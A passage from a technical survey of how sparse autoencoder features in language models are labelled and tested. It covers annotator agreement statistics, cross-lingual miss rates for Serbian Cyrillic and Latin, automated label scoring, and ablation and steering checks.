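which is 0.124 / 0.424, or about 0.29. Two people who use three categories in the same proportions can't have a chance agreement below 1/3. The two researchers must therefore have used the categories in different proportions, for example because one of them chose "shift" where the other chose "equivalent". Clearer definitions might resolve much of this kind of disagreement.

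### Two experts and 17 categories

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the few agreement figures for people sorting SAE features into categories. The study tested whether language models infer connections that the evidence doesn't support. In one task, a model was given 39 statements about the good and bad deeds of two groups of animals and chose a teammate from one group. Both groups had the same proportion of good deeds, but most models strongly preferred the group with twice as many statements.

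The researchers sorted SAE features into 17 categories to study what changed inside three of the models when the prompt told them to weigh the evidence properly. Two general categories covered grammatical structure and task instructions. The other 15, five for each of the three tasks, included "character names", "company identifiers" and "temporal markers". Annotators could also leave a feature uncategorized.

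For each feature, the researchers gathered the top-activating tokens and some passages, and GPT-4o suggested categories. Two experts then each chose a category independently. They agreed on 84.2% of the features (kappa = 0.79), and a third expert settled the disagreements.

These figures imply a chance agreement of (0.842 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about 0.25. Because the published kappa is rounded, chance agreement could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.27. It would have been only 0.06 if the experts had used all 17 categories equally often. Four equally common categories would give 0.25, so the experts probably put most of the features in a few categories. Agreement on the rarer categories could be much lower than 84.2%, but Mai and colleagues don't report agreement by category.

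The paper also doesn't report how many features the experts sorted, so readers can't tell how precise the kappa is. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.66 to 0.92 with 50 features and 0.76 to 0.82 with 1,000.

GPT-4o's suggestions are a bigger problem, because both experts saw them. If both had accepted every suggestion, kappa would have been 1. Suppose they accepted the suggestion without much thought on 70% of the features. To reach 84.2% agreement overall, they would then need to agree on only 47% of the rest, which is a kappa of about 0.30 at the same chance level. There is no evidence that the experts were this careless, but the published figures are consistent with it. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* calls this risk "pre-annotation bias". Having one expert work without suggestions would have removed this source of agreement.

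The study's results are a reason for caution about GPT-4o in particular. On a scale where 4 means "uncertain", people gave an average rating of 4.34 for how likely it was that two loosely related events were connected, while GPT-4o's average was 5.89. Judging a story is a different task from naming a feature, but a tendency to find connections would be unhelpful in both.

The study's task prompts are in English, and the researchers did not test the features in any other language. "Character names" and "temporal markers" resemble the labels that people hope to find for features shared across languages, but the kappa of 0.79 is evidence only that two experts could sort features consistently while reading English.

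### Native speakers who tagged errors

The closest multilingual comparison is a study where annotators labelled a model's mistakes rather than its features. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) had the multilingual model EuroLLM translate single words and replaced some of its activations with those for a different word, to see whether it would produce the new word in the right language. One native speaker for each output language (English, Chinese and Russian) then classified the outputs that didn't exactly match the expected word.

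Their categories require decisions much like those a feature labeller makes. "Foreigner" for "outlander" is a synonym, "drink" for "liquor" is a broader term, and "honeybee" for "insect" is a narrower one. "Dress" for "skirt" is another member of the same group, while "arrow" for "archer" is only related in meaning. When several categories applied, annotators followed a decision tree to determine which took priority.

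All three annotators labelled the same 120 English outputs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63. Körner and colleagues made the sample deliberately difficult by leaving out exact matches, which a program had tagged, and limiting plainly wrong outputs to 20, because these are usually easy to recognise. If the eight remaining categories were about equally common, this kappa means that two annotators agreed on roughly 68% of the outputs.

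English outputs were the only ones that all three annotators labelled, so the study has no agreement figure for Chinese or Russian. Only one of the three was included as the native speaker of English, which means the kappa does not measure agreement between native speakers of the same language. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how well the annotators knew English words, but two native speakers could also disagree over "outlander" and "foreigner".

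### Blind ratings in 2023 and 2024

Earlier studies often asked people whether features were interpretable at all, using designs that guarded against bias but did not measure agreement. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one person did all the blind ratings of features and neurons. The rater also looked at separate bands of activation, and the stronger bands fitted the interpretations better than the weaker ones.

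With only one rater, the researchers could not measure agreement, but they checked the overall result with a language model. They gave Claude its own explanations of features and neurons and asked it which tokens each feature or neuron would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports the rater's conclusion that features are easier to interpret than neurons, but it does not show that a second person would have given any particular feature the same rating.

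*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used raters to compare gated autoencoders with standard ones. The raters saw randomly chosen features in random order and did not know which autoencoder or layer each came from.

| Model | Raters | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 5 | 150 |
| Gemma-7B | 7 | 192 |

The raters did not know which part of the model a feature came from, except for the features from Gemma's attention layers, which they judged separately because of a debugging problem.

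Each rater of Pythia features judged one feature from each autoencoder, and the total of 150 suggests that no two raters shared a feature. This is a sensible way to compare autoencoders because a rater's generosity applies to both kinds and largely cancels out. Rating each feature once also covers twice as many features as rating each one twice. But without shared features, nobody can calculate how often the raters would have agreed. Having all five rate the same 20 extra features would have given at least a rough estimate.

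### When annotators share a mistake

Two annotators who read the same misleading examples can agree on the same wrong label. The BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues shows the extent of this problem, because agreement can be calculated from its counts of annotators who found a pattern.

| Sets of ten sentences | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for neurons | 92% | 0.70 | 0.89 |
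| Top sentences for random directions | 82% | −0.10 | 0.78 |
| Random sentences | 62% | 0.14 | 0.32 |

For random directions, 82% agreement and an AC1 of 0.78 look respectable, even though the patterns were illusory. Kappa is slightly negative because the annotators never agreed that a set had no pattern. This low value isn't evidence of the illusion either, because kappa would be just as low if nearly every direction had represented a real concept and the annotators had disagreed about a few unclear ones.

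In multilingual work, the activating examples can mislead by leaving out languages. Liu and colleagues describe feature 1830 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. The website Neuronpedia stores 45 activating examples for it, most of which feature the English word "the". When the researchers ran each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in the model's vocabulary through the model on its own, the feature fired on 22, none of which appears in the stored examples. They include "inthe" (activation 29.00), the Italian "Nei" ("in the", activation 21.75), and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew.

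Two annotators who read only the 45 examples could easily agree that the feature responds to "the". A third annotator would not help, because they would lack the same evidence. In tests of the team's most specific label, Italian forms such as "nel" and "nella", the feature fired on all the sentences written to match the label and on none of those written to fall just outside it. But this label does not cover the French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew forms.

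Annotators can agree on a correct label that has little to do with what a model has learned. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their language model and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the autoencoder's features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Two annotators would easily agree on those labels, and the labels would correctly describe when the features fire, even though the shuffling had destroyed whatever the model had learned.

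### A design for several languages

To find out whether a feature has the same label in English and Korean, researchers could use a procedure that requires at least four annotators, two native speakers of each language.

1. Collect separate examples in each language, from similar kinds of text, and include weak activations. Translations of the same sentences are less suitable at this stage because they would give both groups the same topics.
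2. Split the examples in each language into two sets, so that the two speakers of that language read different passages for the same feature. If they still agree, the label does not depend on one particular selection.
3. Mix in language-specific features and sets of random passages. Otherwise nearly every correct answer is "shared concept", and kappa has little to measure.
4. Have every annotator work alone, in their own language and without machine suggestions. They write a description before choosing a category, so that the category list does not influence the wording.
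5. Compare the labels only after everyone has finished. Bilingual judges decide which descriptions match, without knowing which pairs belong to the same feature. Some pairs should come from different features, to show how often unrelated labels match by accident.
6. Publish the counts behind every statistic, the number of features and the original descriptions.

Two speakers per language are needed to interpret the comparison between languages. The following invented results show why.

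| Pair of annotators | Kappa in study 1 | Kappa in study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English and English | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Korean and Korean | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| English and Korean | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In study 1, each group labels its own examples consistently, but the groups disagree with each other. Many features may therefore respond to something different in Korean, although the researchers would first have to check that both groups understood the categories in the same way. In study 2, even the two Korean speakers often disagree, so the low agreement between languages is weak evidence about the features. With only one speaker per language, both studies would have produced the same single kappa of 0.45.

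The disagreements are also worth reading one by one. If both English speakers write "month names" and both Korean speakers write "numbers before a unit of time", they may be describing the same pattern in different tokens. March in Korean is "3월", a numeral followed by the character for "month". A Korean sentence containing "3개월" ("three months"), which has a number before a unit of time but isn't a month name, would help decide between the two labels.

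## Testing whether a label holds in another language

An annotator who has read only English passages can test whether the label "month names" holds in Korean by running the model on Korean text and recording where the feature fires. The most detailed test of this kind, Sripad Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, examines labels written by a language model. The usual way of scoring these labels is poorly suited to finding those that fail in another language.

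### How a language model writes and scores labels

A language model can write labels from the same top-activating examples that people read. Since nobody can check thousands of labels by hand, a language model also scores them, often with two methods from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024).

In detection, the scoring model reads the label and a mix of passages, and predicts which passages make the feature fire. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model checks whether the right tokens are marked. One worked example in the fuzzing prompt uses a label about the "tight end" position in American football. The marks fit the label in a passage about the player Rob Gronkowski, where they are on "tight end", but not in a passage about coaches, where they are on "about" and "men". A passage counts as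 correct only if every marked token fits the label.

Fuzzing can distinguish between labels that detection can't. If a month feature's examples all come from school newsletters, the labels "schools" and "month names" both lead the scoring model to pick "The school reopens in March" in detection. In fuzzing, where "March" is marked in that sentence, only "month names" fits the mark.

Andrylie and colleagues used both methods on their 540 language-specific features. For each feature, GPT-4.1 read 40 top-activating examples, with 32 tokens of context around the activating token, and wrote a label. Each method then scored the label on 50 examples that activated the feature, at strengths from weak to strong, and 50 that did not. The run cost about $50, or roughly nine cents per feature, with $5 spent on labels and $45 on scoring.

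The median accuracy was 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, where guessing would give 0.5. Mean precision, the share of the model's picks that activated the feature, was 0.85. Mean recall, the share of activating examples that the model picked, was 0.64. For a feature with this precision and recall, the model would find 32 of the 50 activating examples and wrongly pick about six of the others.

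Andrylie and colleagues argue that recall is low because the labels describe the strongest examples, which come from one or a few languages, while the scoring also covers weaker activations. This is plausible, but weak activations could lower recall even if all the text were in one language. Calculating recall for each language within the same band of activation strength would show how much of the loss is due to language.

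A high score doesn't show that a label holds in every language. Suppose a feature fires on English months but never on Korean ones, and its label is "month names". All 50 activating examples mention an English month. If the 50 silent examples are random passages, one might mention a Korean month. The scoring model would wrongly predict that the feature fires on that passage but get the other 99 examples right, for an accuracy of 99%. The miss rate avoids this problem because it measures how often the feature is silent on text that contains the concept.

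Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) names pipeline choices in its subtitle as the main source of variation in such scores. It measures detection and fuzzing by AUC, the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. With yes/no answers and equal numbers of both kinds, AUC is the same as accuracy. With 10 activating passages and 90 silent ones, a model that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 0.9 but an AUC of 0.5. The study's detection prompt is unclear because it asks which passages have the feature but defines the answer 0 as meaning that "the tokens are mislabeled", which belongs to fuzzing.

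### Writing new text from the label

Detection and fuzzing both use passages from an existing collection. To test labels in *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) also had a language model write new text from each label, then measured whether the feature fired on it. They call the result generative accuracy, and use predictive accuracy for how well a label predicts activations on text that wasn't used to write it. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 2B, with labels written by Neuronpedia's method and by their own.

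| Layer | Neuronpedia, predictive | Neuronpedia, generative | SAGE, predictive | SAGE, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 23 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The Neuronpedia labels predict activations about equally well in all four layers, but from layer 7 on, text written from the labels often fails to activate the feature. The figures for each layer are rough because they come from only ten features.

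SAGE does better because it tests several candidate labels and revises them after seeing the activations. For example, Neuronpedia's method described a feature in Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". New sentences with "won't" and "don't" produced no activation, and the feature actually responded to the ending of "can't".

A feature in GPT-OSS-20B was first labelled as representing land-based habitats, animals and planets. Tests by Han and colleagues showed that it fires strongly on the exact word "terrestrial" and somewhat less reliably on the fragment "restrial". If the first label were right, the feature should also fire on "Landtiere", German for "land animals", but the revised label gives no reason to expect that. Han and colleagues didn't design their tests to compare languages, but an annotator could settle this case with a few German sentences.

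### Letting a model propose and people correct

A mixed procedure saves time but leaves the final label to a person. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) describe one in *BEHAVIORBOX*, a method for finding the kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. For each word, their autoencoder takes 768 numbers from Longformer (a separate text encoder) and the probabilities that the two language models gave the word. Because this input doesn't include either model's activations, the autoencoder's 3,000 features can't show what either model represents, but the labelling procedure would work equally well for ordinary SAE features.

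Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives up to 20 of the words that activate a feature most, each in context. It judges whether the words form a coherent group and, if so, describes the group. In a second round, it receives the label with the examples and scores the label.

| Score | Meaning | What Claude adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wrong label, no coherent group | Nothing |
| 1 | Wrong label, but a coherent group | A new label |
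| 2 | Accurate label that misses a more specific pattern | A more specific label |
| 3 | Accurate and specific label | Nothing |
| −1 | Two coherent groups | A label for each |

Tjuatja and Neubig then check the remaining labels by hand. They rewrite a label that is slightly off, and discard the feature if fewer than ten examples fit the label or the examples have nothing in common. They don't say in their description of the procedure how many labels they rewrote or discarded, so it's hard to tell how much the human check contributed.

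The list of labels shows why such a check is useful. In one comparison, three features are labelled "references to original illustrations" in HTML file "documentation", "metadata" and "versions", and a fourth has a similar label. All four have identical performance figures, and Tjuatja and Neubig note that some features in their lists fire on largely the same words. The labels probably differ more because of Claude's word choice than because of any difference between the features.

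Tjuatja and Neubig remove the examples that don't fit a label before they calculate the final figures, which would be risky in multilingual work. If 35 of a feature's 50 examples are English months and 15 are Korean numerals, "month names" fits every example left after the removal, and the evidence that the feature behaves differently in Korean is gone. A labeller should keep the examples that don't fit and count them by language.

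### Serbian in two alphabets

Karne chose Serbian because a program can convert its Cyrillic spelling into its Latin spelling without loss, so the two versions of a sentence have the same language, words and meaning.

The test uses 300 sentences from FLORES+, about a third each from news, educational texts and travel guides. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Each version also has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script, for a total of 3,600 texts.

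Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers of each language checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning and sounded natural, and corrected those that didn't. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian ones and 71% of the Serbian ones without changes. On the 100 sentences per language that both speakers checked, their agreement, measured by AC1, was 1.0 for English, 0.87 for Russian and 0.63 for Serbian. Cohen's kappa was lower for Russian (0.21) than for Serbian (0.40) because the Russian speakers rejected so few paraphrases.

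These figures measure agreement about paraphrases, and no native speaker judged a feature label. The rougher Serbian paraphrases can't explain the main result, because it uses the original Serbian translations from FLORES+. Using the paraphrases instead changes the miss rates by only one to three percentage points.

Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B, with autoencoders of 16,384 features, and recorded which features were active at the last token of each text. The overlap between two texts is the Jaccard index,

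J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of active features. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had an average overlap of 0.39 across layers, compared with 0.13 for English sentences and unrelated Russian ones. The overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

At layer 31, an average text has about 22 active features at its last token. For two texts with 22 active features each, an overlap of 0.39 means that they share about 12, and 0.13 means about five. Some of those five probably respond to the end of a sentence. The rest of the overlap is good evidence that many features respond to something that stays the same when the language, alphabet and wording change. The two Serbian versions of a sentence overlap by 0.73 on average, or about 19 features out of 22.

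### Miss rates in four layers

Overlap between sets of features doesn't show whether a particular label is right. To test labels, Karne selected features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. Claude Sonnet had written their labels through Neuronpedia. After a separate model sorted the labels, Karne kept those that describe content, such as "diseases and conditions", and dropped those about spelling, formatting or a particular language, which made up a third of the total.

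Each remaining pair of a feature i and a sentence s is one test case. For a version c of the sentences, for example Serbian Cyrillic, the miss rate in layer ℓ is

MR_ℓ(c) = (1 / |P_ℓ|) Σ_{(i,s) ∈ P_ℓ} 1[i ∉ F_ℓ(s_c)]

P_ℓ is the set of test cases in that layer, s_c is version c of sentence s, and F_ℓ(s_c) is the set of features active at its last token. The bracket is 1 if feature i is inactive at that token and 0 if it is active.

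| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic / Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

Layer 53 has 1,392 test cases. The features did not activate on about 100 of the English paraphrases, 360 of the Serbian Latin sentences and 480 of the Serbian Cyrillic ones. At layer 16, the results for the four versions are much closer together, and those for the two Serbian alphabets are almost the same.

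At layer 53, features fired on only about 5% of the unrelated sentences, so their rate of two thirds on the Cyrillic translations is far above chance. At layer 16, they fired on about 22% of the unrelated sentences. A feature that fires that often on unrelated text is unlikely to represent anything as narrow as "airport", so the layer 16 figures probably come largely from features that fire on many kinds of text.

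The pattern also appears with labels from Gemini and in two smaller versions of Gemma 3. At the deepest layer tested in each, the miss rate for Cyrillic was 1.33 times the rate for Latin in the 12B model and 1.18 times in the 1B model. Karne did not repeat the label test on other model families.

### How the design affects the gap

The selection rule makes Serbian look worse relative to English and Russian. Suppose each feature in a model has an 80% chance of firing on its concept in any given language, independently of the other languages. If a researcher keeps only the features that fire in English, none of them will fail in English but about 20% will fail in Serbian, even though the model handles both languages equally well. Selecting on Serbian would make English look worse instead.

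The selection in Karne's study is less extreme, because the English and Russian miss rates come from different wordings than the ones used for selection. But they still come from the two languages in which the features had to fire to be selected. Karne therefore describes the differences between languages as upper bounds. A useful check would be to select features on Serbian and Russian and count how many fail to fire on English.

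Because of this rule, the miss rates are also only weak evidence for Karne's proposed explanation that features fail more often on forms that are rarer in the training data. The rates are lowest in English, which makes up 40–45% of web pages, higher in Russian (6–7%) and highest in Serbian (less than 0.3%), but English and Russian are also the two languages used for selection.

The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets avoids most of this problem, because neither Serbian version was used in the selection. The selection used English and Russian sentences, which cover both alphabets. At layer 53, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.23 to 1.48, so the extra misses in Cyrillic are unlikely to be due to chance. Serbs are thought to use Latin more than Cyrillic online, by roughly 70 to 30, which fits the explanation based on training data.

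The tokenizer is an unlikely cause of the gap. It splits a Serbian word into 2.3 tokens on average in Cyrillic and 2.0 in Latin, but Karne found that the difference in token counts explains only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two versions. However, that calculation used overlap averaged over all layers, not the miss rates at layer 53.

Reading only the last token is a bigger limitation. Neuronpedia's labels describe the passages in which a feature is most active, and that activity can occur anywhere in the passage, but the test checks only the end of the sentence. In one published case, a layer 16 feature labelled "airport" is active at the end of the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about Timbuktu, but not at the end of the Cyrillic version. It may still have fired on the Cyrillic word for "airport". Karne chose the last token because averaging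 over all tokens or taking the maximum separated related sentences less cleanly from unrelated ones. That is a good reason to use it when comparing whole sets of features, but the activation on the word that names the concept is more informative for testing a single label.

A related feature may also fire in place of the labelled one. When the feature labelled "Olympic athletes" doesn't fire on a Cyrillic sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, for example, a broader feature for sport may fire. The label would still be wrong about Serbian Cyrillic, but the model would have kept the concept. Karne raises this possibility and leaves it to future work. A simple first check would be to list the features that fire only on the Cyrillic version.

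### When the sentence doesn't contain the concept

A feature's failure to fire on a sentence contradicts its label only if the sentence contains the concept. The miss rate is based on the assumption that it does, because the feature fired on the English and Russian versions. Karne checked this assumption by hand on 60 misses, 15 from each layer.

The label at least partly described the feature's top-activating examples in 92% of cases. But the concept was clearly present in only 25 of the 60 missed sentences and partly present in another ten. Going by the label, the feature should not have fired on the remaining 25, so it is unclear why it fired on their English and Russian versions. Karne could see the layer and the alphabet when annotating, and was the only annotator, so there is no agreement figure.

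Four published examples show how much a label's wording matters. In each, the feature fired on the other three versions but not on the Serbian Cyrillic one.

| Claude's label | Gemini's label | What the sentence is about |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | Animals in studies | Mice that used to be diabetic |
| Airport | Airport security | Timbuktu, a poor town with tourists and an airport |
| Emergency preparedness | Emergency preparedness and response | Negotiations with prisoners whose demands are unclear |
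| Historical events | Negative historical events | A photographer who died in hospital |

The mice example is a clear miss under either label. The second case is a miss for "airport" but not for "airport security". The other two sentences fit their labels loosely at best.

Multiplying the miss rates by 58%, the share of missed sentences with the concept at least partly present, would not correct them properly. Karne's check covered only misses, and the concept may also be absent from many sentences on which the features did fire. Including the features whose labels don't describe content also leaves the ratio between the alphabets statistically indistinguishable from the published one. The figures are therefore best read as a measure of how consistently features fire across translations. They are indirect evidence about labels, since only the check of 60 cases compares a label with what the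 sentence says.

### Translating seven-token fragments

Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, used far more text but checked it much less thoroughly. They took English phrases from Neuronpedia that activate features of Gemma 2 2B to more than 80% of their maximum. From each phrase they kept seven tokens, the most activated one and three on either side. They then machine-translated the results into nine languages, producing about six million phrases.

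They then compared the mean activation in high-resource languages, such as Chinese and Spanish, with that in Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi, Malayalam and Hindi:

Δ = 100 × (mean for high-resource languages − mean for the others) / mean for high-resource languages

The gap was largest in layer 6, at 26.27%, and was still 19.89% in layer 25.

A gap in mean activation can arise because features fire more weakly or because some don't fire at all, so it is not a miss rate. Δ would be 26% if every feature fired 26% more weakly in the second group, or if 26% of equally strong features did not fire there and the rest were unchanged. A label such as "month names" would still hold for a feature that fired more weakly, but not for one that did not fire.

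Short fragments also make translation mistakes more likely. Suppose a feature for units of length fires on "yard" in "The surveyor measured the gap, and the wall was only a yard from the house". If the fragment is only "was only a yard from the house", it no longer mentions measuring, and a Spanish translation might use "patio", which means a courtyard. The feature should not fire on that word. Such mistakes are probably more common in Malayalam than in Spanish, so they would widen the gap between the groups. Sin and colleagues list this bias among their limitations. English words left unchanged in the translation would have the opposite effect, because the feature could still fire on them.

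Some features also respond to things that have no equivalent in the other language. A feature for the ending of "can't" should not activate on Hindi text, and its inactivity there is not evidence against its label. The study includes features regardless of their label, so the gap reflects both features that fail to recognise a concept in another language and features that are specific to English.

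Both studies find weaker or less reliable activations in languages with less training text, but they differ on how this gap changes with depth. The gap that Sin and colleagues measured shrinks somewhat towards the end of the network. In Karne's test, the difference between the Serbian average and the English paraphrases grows from 6 percentage points at layer 16 to 23 at layer 53. The studies used different models and measures, but only Karne used professional translations of whole sentences, so Karne's result is the better guide for someone labelling features in late layers.

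### What to record with a hand label

A hand labeller can avoid many of these problems by collecting sentences with the concept and similar sentences without it in every language, then counting how often the feature fails to activate on the concept and how often it activates on the sentences without it. Parallel sentences are a good source of sentences with the concept, provided that a speaker of the language confirms which word expresses it and the labeller checks the activation on all of that word's tokens.

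If all the sentences are translations of English passages that activate the feature, English has the same advantage as in Karne's selection. Some should therefore start as Greek or Korean passages that activate it and be translated into English.

Here are invented results for feature 4,217, with 30 sentences of each kind in each language.

| Language | Fires on sentences with a month | Miss rate | Fires on sentences without one |
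|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30 | 0% | 1 |
| French | 29 | 3% | 1 |
| Greek | 18 | 40% | 0 |
| Korean | 30 | 0% | 14 |

The miss rate is as good in Korean as in English, but the feature also fires on 14 Korean sentences without a month. If most of these contain expressions such as "3개월" ("three months"), "month names" is too narrow a label for Korean. In Greek, the labeller should look at the 12 sentences where the feature doesn't fire before concluding anything. They may all use the same few months, or an inflected form that the tokenizer splits differently.

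Thirty sentences are enough to find large problems but not small ones. A feature with a true miss rate of 10% would still fire on all 30 about 4% of the time.

A label based on this table could read: "Names of months in English and French. Misses about 40% of them in Greek. In Korean, also fires on periods of several months. Not tested in other languages." Anyone who wants to use the feature on Thai text would then know to test it there first.

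## Testing a label by changing the feature

A feature that fires on every month name in English and French may have no influence on what the model writes next. Researchers test this by ablating the feature or steering with it, then comparing the output with that of an unchanged run.

### Features that detect and features that act

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compare the text that activates a feature with the text it promotes. They list the 20 tokens that the feature's direction favours most, using the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for the next token. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much raising the feature favours the listed tokens after a neutral opening, "In my experience,".

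In a sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reverses in the last third. Both scores are low in the layers between.

Feature 9508 in layer 8 has an input score of 0.82 and fires on the word "primary". When Arad and colleagues raised it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly. They count this as failed steering, but "school" naturally follows "primary", so the result fits the label "the word 'primary'" quite well. Feature 8827 in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an input score of zero, so none of its strongest activating tokens is on its list of "hair" tokens. At a well-chosen strength, it made the model describe a girl whose hair was a mess. An annotator reading only the activating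 text would probably have missed that effect.

The annotator has to decide whether a label describes the text the model has just processed or the text it is about to generate. Increasing a month feature's activation at the word "March" may well make the model generate a year, because years often follow months, and this would not count against the label "month names".

### How to change one activation

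The procedure is nearly the same for ablation and steering.

1. Run the model up to the layer where the autoencoder sits, and compute the feature activations f from the model's activations x.
2. Replace fᵢ with a chosen value v. For ablation, v is zero. For steering, it is often a multiple of the feature's highest activation on ordinary text.
3. Decode the changed activations and add back the reconstruction error, x − x̂, so that whatever the autoencoder failed to capture stays as it was.
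4. Run the remaining layers and compare the next-token probabilities, or the finished text, with those from an unchanged run.

Because the decoder only adds up directions, steps 2 and 3 amount to

x′ = x + (v − fᵢ) dᵢ

In the invented example, feature 4,217 has an activation of 6.1 on "March", so ablation subtracts 6.1 times its direction. If the feature's highest activation on ordinary text is 8, steering it to five times that value, or 40, adds 33.9 times the direction. On "school" the activation is already zero, so ablation changes nothing. Ablation can therefore test a label only on text where the feature fires. Steering also works on other text, but it often needs activations far above the normal range. Steering shows what the feature can make the model do, which may differ from its effect at normal strength.

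### What the label "plural" predicts

The table uses sentence openings from the test set that Brinkmann and colleagues built for their study of grammar. If the label "plural" means that the subject is plural, these predictions about the next word follow.

| Language | Ablation after a plural subject | Steering after a singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| English | "The scientists": "discover" becomes less likely | "The scientist": "discover" becomes more likely |
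| French | "Les docteurs": "sont" ("are") becomes less likely | "Le docteur": "sont" becomes more likely |
| German | "Die Schauspieler": "sind" ("are") becomes less likely | "Der Schauspieler": "sind" becomes more likely |
| Turkish | "Hemşireler sonraki adımlardan emin": "değiller" ("are not") becomes less likely | "Hemşire sonraki adımlardan emin": "değiller" becomes more likely |

Chinese verbs have no plural form, so a Chinese verb should stay the same under either intervention. Turkish nouns stay singular after a number, as in "üç kitap" ("three books", literally "three book"), so this phrase should activate a feature for plural meaning but not one for plural endings.

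Another pair in the test set begins "The parents near the cars" and "The parent near the cars". Both contain the plural noun "cars", but only the one with "parents" takes "were". If a feature fires equally on "cars" in both and ablating it there does not affect the verb, "plural noun" is a better label than "plural subject".

These predictions need controls, because a large enough change to a model's activations will disrupt almost any behaviour. For steering, researchers can add random feature directions of the same total length. For ablation, the control features should fire on the same sentences about as strongly as the feature being tested. Randomly chosen features are a poor control because most features are inactive on any given token, so removing them has no effect.

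Comparing a feature with language-specific ones helps to test whether it is shared across languages. Ablating a plural feature that fires only in French should harm French agreement but not German agreement, whereas ablating a shared plural feature should harm both. Testing the model on unrelated tasks shows whether the damage is confined to the concept. If the model also makes more errors with past and present tense, or can no longer name the capital of Peru, the effect on plurals is much weaker evidence for the label.

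### Removing grammatical features from a classifier

Brinkmann and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. These include Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew, Hindi, Korean, Turkish and most of the larger European languages. They trained an autoencoder on layer 16 of each model, using 250 million tokens of mainly English text.

To check Llama's autoencoder on other languages, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. On a scale from 0 (activations wiped out) to 1 (activations unchanged), it scored 0.93 for English and French, 0.85 for Turkish and 0.81 for Chinese. They report scores for nine languages, only eight of them among the 23, so the autoencoder's quality on Korean or Hebrew, for example, is unknown.

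The grammatical concepts come from Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences in which each word carries grammatical annotations. They include number, gender, tense, case and negation, and the researchers kept only concepts with annotations in at least six languages. For each concept and language, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the sum of a sentence's activations. They then estimated every feature's influence on that classifier:

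influence of feature i ≈ (aᵢ′ − aᵢ) × slope of m with respect to aᵢ

Here m is the classifier's score, aᵢ is the feature's activation on one input and aᵢ′ is its activation on a matching input without the concept. The researchers took the slope at ten points between the two activations, which is more accurate than using a single point.

The lists of the 32 most influential features for each concept overlapped by up to 50% between languages, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. At 50%, two lists share about 21 features. Feature 22860 was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

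Brinkmann and colleagues report that Llama's classifiers had near-chance accuracy, averaging 61%, after they ablated all the multilingual features, those on the lists of at least two languages. Ablating only the quarter of these features that mattered in the most languages lowered accuracy to 64%, so a small group of very widely shared features accounts for most of the effect. For comparison, the researchers also ablated the features on only one language's list, and they conclude that the classifiers depend mainly on the shared ones.

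Some of the drop is expected, because the researchers chose these features for their influence on the same classifiers. Comparing them with single-language features from the same lists partly controls for this, but the shared features may have ranked higher on those lists. Removing equal numbers of shared and single-language features with equal estimated influence would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers do not report a control with random features.

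The experiment also changes what a classifier can detect in the model, not what the model outputs. The project page, *Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), obscures this by describing the result as a fall in the model's own ability to predict grammatical properties. But Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large influence on a classifier had no similar influence on the model's output.

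The lists for different concepts also overlap, by 13.9% on average and by 40.6% for singular and masculine. French "il" ("he") is both, so an annotator could easily label a feature "masculine" when "masculine singular" would be more accurate. Feminine singular and masculine plural examples would help the annotator decide between the two labels.

### Editing a translation with one feature

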